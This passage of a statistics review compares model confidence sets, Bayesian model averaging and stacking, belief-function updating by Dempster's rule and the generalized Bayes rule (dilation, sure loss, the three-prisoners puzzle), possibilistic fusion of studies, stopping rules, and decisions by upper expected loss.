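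In simulations with strongly correlated variables, a competing method that conditions on the selection sometimes gave infinitely long intervals, while Lin's intervals were always finite. A second version of Lin's method can also cover unselected variables. After both methods were rescaled to 90% coverage, its intervals had a median length of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for the de-biased LASSO. In a data set with 71 samples and 4,088 genes, the most frequently selected genes were chosen in only 30% of 50 random splits. The method gives contours for their effects, but no plausibility for the claim that a particular subset is correct.

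### Confidence sets of models

Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced the model confidence set in 2011. It aims to contain every model that has the lowest expected loss on the list, and as *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) stresses, it does not assume that any listed model generated the data. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) sets out the algorithm:

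1. Start with all the models.
2. Test whether those remaining have equal expected loss.
3. If the test rejects, remove the model that performs worst and return to step 2.
4. If it doesn't reject, stop. The remaining models form the set.

The test statistic is usually the largest standardized difference in average loss, and the bootstrap is used to judge whether it is too large to be due to chance. For the two coins, the procedure amounts to the log-loss test above.

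The argument that repeated testing doesn't multiply the errors is that, in large samples, the procedure should remove all the inferior models before it removes a best one. It can then make a mistake only when all the remaining models are equally good, and at that point the test wrongly rejects with probability α. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, report a gap in the original proof. Its conditions concern sets of models fixed in advance, but the algorithm tests sets that depend on the data.

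Model confidence sets can be much smaller than near-minimizer sets. In the earlier example, three classifiers had error rates of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35 on the same 1,000 cases, and the near-minimizer set contained the first two. Those two differ by 0.05, which is at least 2.4 standard errors no matter how their mistakes overlap, so the model confidence set would contain only the first. However, the guarantee for model confidence sets holds only for large samples.

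The original method also requires a fixed sample size and models whose relative performance doesn't drift. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) use e-values to remove both requirements, provided that differences in loss are bounded or have light tails. With probability at least 1 − α, their sets contain all the best models at every time point simultaneously, so a researcher can check them daily and stop at any time.

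When performance changes over time, "best" needs a definition. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who is ideal from Monday to Saturday but slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays. This forecaster is the best on average so far, but no forecaster is best if that means never being beaten on any day. In their study of wind-gust forecasts, which used running averages, some methods dropped out of the set and later returned.

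### How large the sets get when models are close

Kim and Ramdas treat the problem as finding the smallest of several means, each of which is a model's expected loss. To test whether model r is best, they use half the data to pick its strongest-looking rival and the other half to run a one-sided t-test of r against that rival. They repeat this for every r, and the confidence set contains the models that are not rejected. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla adapted their sample splitting to this problem similarly, at about the same time. As in the general method, the test needs no correction for the number of candidates, and it allows ties and highly correlated models.

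The sets again cover each tied model separately, not all of them together. For the two coins, 5% one-sided tests keep each model in about 95% of samples but keep both in only about 90%. To cover all tied models together, one can divide α by the number of models. Kim and Ramdas also offer a less conservative version, which first screens out clearly inferior models and then divides α by the number left.

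They compare several methods on 100 models with 1,000 observations. In the hardest case, one model is best and the other 99 all have a risk 0.1 higher, with independent losses of standard deviation 1. If one knew in advance which model was best, a one-sided test would exclude any given rival about 72% of the time. Without knowing this, Kim and Ramdas's method, averaged over ten random splits, excludes it 31% of the time. Because the 99 worse models are interchangeable, the set contains about 70 models on average. The Hansen procedure did not exclude the rival they tracked in any of 500 simulated data sets, so its sets held nearly all 100 models. *The Model Confidence Set package for R* (2014), which describes software for that procedure, also says that it usually leaves many models.

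A rival model is easier to exclude when its losses are correlated with the best model's, because the difference between their losses is less noisy. At a correlation of 0.8, a version that accounts for this noise excluded the tracked rival 99% of the time.

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Kim and Ramdas prove that no valid method can reliably exclude a model whose risk exceeds the lowest by much less than

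√( max(1, log τ) / n ),

where τ is the number of other models that are hard to tell apart from the best and not much better than the one in question. Their method attains this limit up to a constant factor when the losses have light tails. Having many close rivals raises the limit only slowly, through the logarithm, but halving the gap that one can detect takes about four times as much data.

### The Bayesian reply

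If one of the listed models is true, posterior probabilities converge to the right answer, as both Oelrich and colleagues and Yang and Zhu accept. For the coins, the chance of strong support for the wrong model is also limited at every sample size. If the true probability is 0.6, the likelihood of 0.4 divided by that of 0.6 is an e-value, so it reaches 99 in at most 1/99 of samples. The wrong model therefore gets a posterior probability of 0.99 or more in at most about 1% of samples.

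A Bayesian can thus blame the two-coin result on the list. Checking the models' predictions would show that 516 heads is very unlikely under either model. Adding 0.5 to the list would solve the problem, because with equal priors it would get more than 99.999% of the posterior after 516 heads. Yang and Zhu mention the view that such failures are "user error", but they also think a good method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. In biology, the equivalent of adding 0.5 is to allow trees in which several species split at once, but such trees may be implausible, and the results then depend heavily on the prior.

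Jewson reviews lowering the learning rate as one fix for misspecified posteriors on continuous parameters. Here, it only delays extreme probabilities. A rate of 0.1 divides the log odds by ten, which makes extreme probabilities very rare after 1,000 tosses, but after 100,000 tosses one model again gets a probability above 0.99 in about 72% of samples.

Another reply is that nobody has to choose a single model. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability. For the coins this changes little, since the weights are usually close to 0 and 1 and the averaged prediction is close to 0.4 or 0.6. Stacking instead chooses the weights whose combined prediction does best on left-out data. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and Yuling Yao and colleagues adapted it to Bayesian predictions in 2018. After 516 heads, stacking gives 0.6 a weight of 0.58 and 0.4 a weight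 of 0.42, so the combined prediction is 0.516, which is close to the truth.

Stacking weights do not measure how likely each model is to be the best, though. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.55, the weights would settle at 0.75 for model 0.6 and 0.25 for model 0.4, and would stay there even after enough tosses to leave no doubt that model 0.6 was the better of the two.

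## Betting, updating and choosing with two numbers instead of one

One Bayesian argument for using a single probability is based on betting rather than error rates. For each hypothesis, a person names one price at which they will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage showed that these prices have to follow the rules of probability. Otherwise, someone can construct a Dutch book, a finite set of bets that the person would accept individually at those prices but that together lose them money whatever the truth is.

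Belief breaks the rules of probability because it isn't additive. In the example where 25 observations average 52, "θ exceeds 50" has belief 0.68 and "θ is 50 or less" has belief 0. Suppose a person sells a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true, and uses the beliefs as prices. The two tickets sell for a total of $0.68, and one of them must pay $1, so the person is certain to lose $0.32.

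### Separate prices for buying and selling

Martin points out that the argument assumes people will take either side of a bet at the same price. Someone with limited evidence can instead treat belief as the most they would pay for a ticket and plausibility as the least they would accept for it, and not trade at prices in between. They would buy "θ exceeds 50" for $0.68 or less and sell it only for $1. They would sell "θ is 50 or less" for $0.32 or more and accept it only for free. Buying both tickets costs at most $0.68 and returns $1, while selling both brings in at least $1.32 and pays out $1.

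If the credal set has at least one member, P, then no set of bets at such prices can be a Dutch book. P(A) is at least bel(A), so buying a ticket on A for bel(A) or less has an expected gain of zero or more under P. P(A) is also at most the plausibility of A, so the same is true of selling the ticket for that plausibility or more. Any combination of these bets therefore has an expected gain of zero or more under P and so cannot lose money in every case. Martin notes that a possibility measure has a non-empty credal set whenever its contour reaches 1, as the calibrated contours do.

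This answers the objection but doesn't favour belief functions over posteriors. Someone who bets using a posterior from a flat prior is also safe from a Dutch book once the data are fixed, and so is someone who never trades because all their beliefs are 0 and all their plausibilities are 1. The bets are also mostly hypothetical, since usually nobody learns the true θ, which they would need to settle them. The bets test whether a person's numbers are consistent with each other, but not whether they are accurate.

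The protection also covers only bets placed after seeing one particular data set. Someone who bets beforehand, changes their prices when the data arrive, and bets again could face a sure loss, depending on how they update.

### Dempster's rule, with numbers

In the form Cuzzolin gives for masses, Dempster's rule multiplies the mass of each set B in the first body of evidence by the mass of each set C in the second, and assigns the product to the intersection of B and C. As before, it discards any mass assigned to the empty set and rescales the rest.

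Take the two earlier bodies of evidence about models a, b and c. The first had masses of 0.5 on {a}, 0.3 on {a, b} and 0.2 on {a, b, c}. The second had 0.4 on {a}, 0.2 on {b}, 0.3 on {a, b} and 0.1 on {a, b, c}. If they are independent, the products add up as follows:

| Intersection | Total of products | After dividing by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| {b} | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| {a, b} | 0.18 | 0.200 |
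| {a, b, c} | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| empty | 0.10 | discarded |

The empty intersection comes from {a} in the first evidence and {b} in the second. Model a now has belief 0.667 and plausibility 0.889.

Conditioning on a fact is the special case in which one of the two bodies of evidence puts all its mass on one set. Suppose we have only the second body of evidence and then learn that b is not the best model. Intersecting every set with {a, c} leaves 0.7 on {a} and 0.1 on {a, c}, and the 0.2 on {b} disappears. After rescaling, a has belief 0.875 and plausibility 1.

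The alternative, the generalized Bayes rule, updates every distribution in the credal set, as Wasserman does. Here it gives a range of 0.8 to 1 for the probability of a. The lower end comes from the distribution that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. That distribution assigns all of the 0.3 on {a, b} to b, so the 0.3 is lost when b is ruled out. Dempster's rule transfers it to a instead.

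Gong and Meng (2017) prove in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that the generalized Bayes interval always contains Dempster's. Dempster's interval can depend on an unintended assumption, although it looks more informative because it is narrower.

### Dilation and sure loss

Gong and Meng illustrate the danger with an old puzzle. One of three condemned prisoners, Adam, Ben and Carl, will receive parole, and each has a probability of 1/3. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard can't lie, and says "Ben". If Carl has the parole, the guard had to name Ben. If Adam has it, the guard was free to choose. Let δ be the probability that the guard names Ben in that case. Then

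Pr(Adam lives | guard names Ben) = δ/(1 + δ).

Nothing in the story determines δ. As δ varies from 0 to 1, Adam's probability of living varies from 0 to 1/2, so the generalized Bayes rule gives that interval. By symmetry, Adam would get the same interval if the guard had named Carl. So Adam begins with a probability of exactly 1/3 and ends up with an interval from 0 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. When every possible piece of information widens the interval, as it does here, the effect is called dilation.

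Dempster's rule gives a precise answer of 1/2 after either name, but this leads to a worse problem, called sure loss. Before the guard speaks, Adam would sell a $1 ticket on his own survival for $0.35. Afterwards, whichever name he hears, he would buy it back for $0.49, losing $0.14 for certain. The answer of 1/2 is correct after a given name only if the guard always gives that name when free to choose, so it can't be correct after both names.

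The generalized Bayes rule never leads to this kind of loss. For any single distribution, the original probability is a weighted average of the updated ones, so the updated probabilities can't all be higher or all be lower than the original.

Whether dilation is a fault depends on how one uses the interval. Gong and Meng find it troubling if the interval is meant to express what one has inferred, because more information should then help. If the two ends are prices, dilation only makes a person decline some bets, while sure loss is unacceptable. A wide interval can also be enough for a decision. After hearing "Ben", Adam should exchange fates with Carl if he can, because Carl's probability of living is between 1/2 and 1 and is at least as high as Adam's for every δ.

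Gong and Meng don't conclude that one rule is always right. In another of their examples, a witness watches a fair coin toss and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler whose chances are completely unknown. The witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of 1/2. The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's probability anywhere from 0 to 1 and dilates the probability of heads from 1/2 to the same interval. If the two results just happened to match, the generalized Bayes answer is sensible. If the witness means that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives. An analyst therefore has to say how the information came about before choosing a rule.

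### Learning from ignorance, and from partial knowledge

The generalized Bayes rule has the same limitation as Wasserman's bounds. Starting from total ignorance, data can't narrow the range of posterior probabilities, because some priors are too extreme for the data to outweigh. If a success probability is either 0.5 or 0.7, and 700 of 1,000 trials succeed, a prior with odds of 10³⁸ to 1 against 0.7 still gives 0.7 a posterior probability below 1%.

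Dempster's rule allows learning from ignorance, because combining a mass of 1 on the whole parameter space with new evidence returns the new evidence, but it permits sure loss. Gong and Meng examine a third rule, the "geometric" rule of Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, which permits sure loss and does not allow learning from ignorance. So none of the three rules both allows learning from ignorance and avoids sure loss, though these requirements seem quite basic.

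Martin's contours avoid the problem because they come from the sampling distribution of the data, not from updating a set of priors. Someone who starts out ignorant also can't suffer Adam's kind of loss, since they would not have sold a ticket for less than $1 or paid anything for one. With some prior information, bets placed before and after seeing the data become a concern, which Martin leaves to other work.

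Martin argues that investigators usually know something about a parameter, but rarely enough to justify one particular prior. They can use the generalized Bayes rule to learn from such partial information, as Wasserman's bounds for seven successes in ten trials showed.

Calibrated contours can also use partial priors, such as the earlier penalty on large subsets of variables in regression. The guarantee then holds on average under every prior that the partial information allows. If the information allows every prior, including those concentrated on a single value, this is ordinary validity, and if it allows only one, the guarantee is an average over that prior, like a Bayesian's. Stronger prior information can therefore make the answers more precise, but the guarantee can then fail in more ways if the information is wrong. Martin describes this theory as still under development.

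### Combining plausibilities from separate studies

Updating is also difficult when the new evidence is another study's plausibility contour. Dempster's rule multiplies independent contours at each parameter value and then rescales them. Suppose two independent studies with continuous data each give a value θ a plausibility of 0.1, so the product is 0.01. If θ is the true value, each plausibility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and their product is 0.01 or less in 5.6% of cases. Treating the product as a plausibility would therefore exclude the true value more than five times as often as it should.

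Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, restores validity in three steps:

1. Combine the contours at each θ with a chosen function, such as the product, the average or the minimum.
2. Replace the result with the probability of getting a value that low if θ is true.
3. Divide by the highest value over all θ, so that the contour reaches 1.

The second step works for the same reason as Martin's original calibration. The third step can only raise plausibilities, so it can't make the method exclude the true value more often.

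With two plausibilities of 0.1, the second step gives 0.056 for the product, 0.02 for the average and 0.19 for the minimum. The analyst has to choose the function without looking at these results, because picking the lowest would lose the guarantee. If the studies may depend on each other in unknown ways, doubling the average is always valid, but here it gives 0.2, which is higher than the other three results.

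Cella tests the method on three small studies of an exponential rate, with 3, 6 and 9 observations. A standard large-sample formula gave a narrow contour but excluded the true rate too often in 10,000 simulated repetitions. A plain average of the contours was valid, and an average that gave more weight to the more precise studies was also valid in the simulation. With weighting, the 90% intervals had an average width of 0.83, compared with 1.26 for the plain average.

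When an analysis splits one data set at random, the same method can make the result more stable by combining the contours from several splits. But Cella found that with 500 observations, the contours from different splits were already so similar that averaging them, with the correction for dependence, gave a less precise result than a single split would have.

### When the stopping rule matters

Under the likelihood principle, a researcher's plan for when to stop collecting data shouldn't affect the evidence about θ. Shafer's likelihood-based belief function obeys this principle, and so do Bayesian posteriors if the prior doesn't depend on the plan. Methods calibrated over repeated samples generally don't obey it. The table compares the methods for nine successes and three failures under two stopping plans.

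| | Twelve trials planned | Stop at third failure |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.5, uniform prior | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Belief that θ exceeds 0.5, uncalibrated likelihood | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| One-sided p-value against θ = 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Belief that θ exceeds 0.5, calibrated likelihood | 0.854 | 0.832 |

The p-value for θ = 0.5 falls below the 5% threshold under one plan but not the other. The calibrated belief changes less, and in the opposite direction. Under the second plan, the experiment could have ended with three failures in a row, which has probability 1/8 if θ is 0.5. That result would fit 0.5 worse than the actual data, so the two-sided contour includes it, but the one-sided p-value doesn't.

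Ignoring a researcher's plan for when to stop can lead to false conclusions about θ, although it seems odd that a private plan should affect what twelve results show. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin until the results look bad for θ = 0.5 is certain to succeed eventually, and can push the uncalibrated plausibility of the true value below any threshold they choose. A Bayesian with a genuine prior still has a guarantee, because the error rate averaged over the prior doesn't depend on when the researcher stops. A guarantee at every fixed θ must either account for the stopping rule or, like the online e-value sets, allow for all stopping rules, which makes the sets wider.

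### Choosing the action with the lowest upper expected loss

A Bayesian can choose an action by averaging its loss over the posterior and taking the action with the lowest average. With a belief function, each distribution in the credal set gives its own average. Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, judge an action by the highest of these, its upper expected loss. Write ℓ(a, θ) for the loss from action a if the parameter is θ. For a contour,

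upper expected loss of a = ∫₀¹ max{ ℓ(a, θ) : pl(θ) > s } ds.

This is the worst loss within each confidence set, averaged over all levels, the same calculation that Raner uses to score contours.

Suppose we estimate θ from an average of 52 with standard deviation 2, and the loss is the squared error. The flat-prior expected loss and the upper expected loss are both 4 for an estimate of 52. For an estimate of 54, they are 8 and 14.4. Both methods lead to an estimate of 52, but the upper expected loss is the higher of the two for any other estimate. Martin and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same action in models with suitable symmetry, under conditions on the loss.

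The two methods can disagree when the interval between belief and plausibility is wide. In the earlier example of two satellites with an estimated distance of 5 and a tracking error of 10, the flat-prior collision probability was 0.017 and the plausibility of a collision was 0.956. Suppose a manoeuvre has a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 20. The Bayesian expected loss of staying put is 0.34, so a Bayesian stays. The upper expected loss of staying put is 19.1, so someone minimising upper expected loss manoeuvres. If a collision were 100 times as bad as a manoeuvre, both would manoeuvre.

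The lower expected loss of staying is 0 because the belief in a collision is 0. The two bounds therefore don't settle whether to move, and the recommendation to move comes entirely from choosing to consider the worst case. Unlike someone offered a bet, an operator can't decline to choose, because doing nothing is also an action. The operator could instead minimize the lower expected loss, or a mixture of the two bounds. Martin and colleagues reject both options because minimizing the lower bound amounts to acting as if the maximum likelihood estimate were the truth, and because they see no basis for treating some distributions in the credal set as more likely than others. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that caution justifies the many unnecessary manoeuvres.

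Validity does ensure that the upper expected loss is seldom far too low. The confidence sets at every level s below pl(θ) contain the true θ, so the worst loss in each is at least ℓ(a, θ). The upper expected loss of a is therefore at least pl(θ) · ℓ(a, θ). It can be as low as α · ℓ(a, θ), for an action with a positive loss, only if pl(θ) is α or less. Hence

Pr_θ( upper expected loss of a ≤ α · ℓ(a, θ) for some such action a ) ≤ α.

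The guarantee covers all actions at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. With α = 0.05, some action's true loss reaches 20 times its upper expected loss in at most 5% of samples. This limit is loose and doesn't ensure that the chosen action is good, but a posterior can still violate it badly. In the earlier example with one observation, a true mean of 1.05 and a flat prior, the posterior probability of the hypothesis "θ is between 1.0 and 1.1" was never above 0.04. If wrongly rejecting this hypothesis has a loss of 1, the true loss of rejection is at least 25 times its expected loss in every sample.

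Martin and colleagues also express this as a bet. A Bayesian should be willing to take an action in return for a payment equal to its expected loss. In 5,000 simulated data sets of 15 trials with a success probability of 0.6, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who did this lost 0.0025 per bet on average, while someone who was paid the upper expected loss instead gained 0.0069. They take the Bayesian's losses as a sign of overconfidence. But the success probability was fixed at 0.6, and if it had been drawn from the uniform prior for each data set, the average loss would have been zero. The second person did better partly because they demanded a higher payment, which they might not be offered in practice.

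The extra caution fades as data accumulate. Martin and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and for continuous losses that are zero outside a bounded region, the upper expected loss of each action converges to its true loss. This doesn't help the satellite operator, who has to choose using whatever tracking data exist before the satellites meet.
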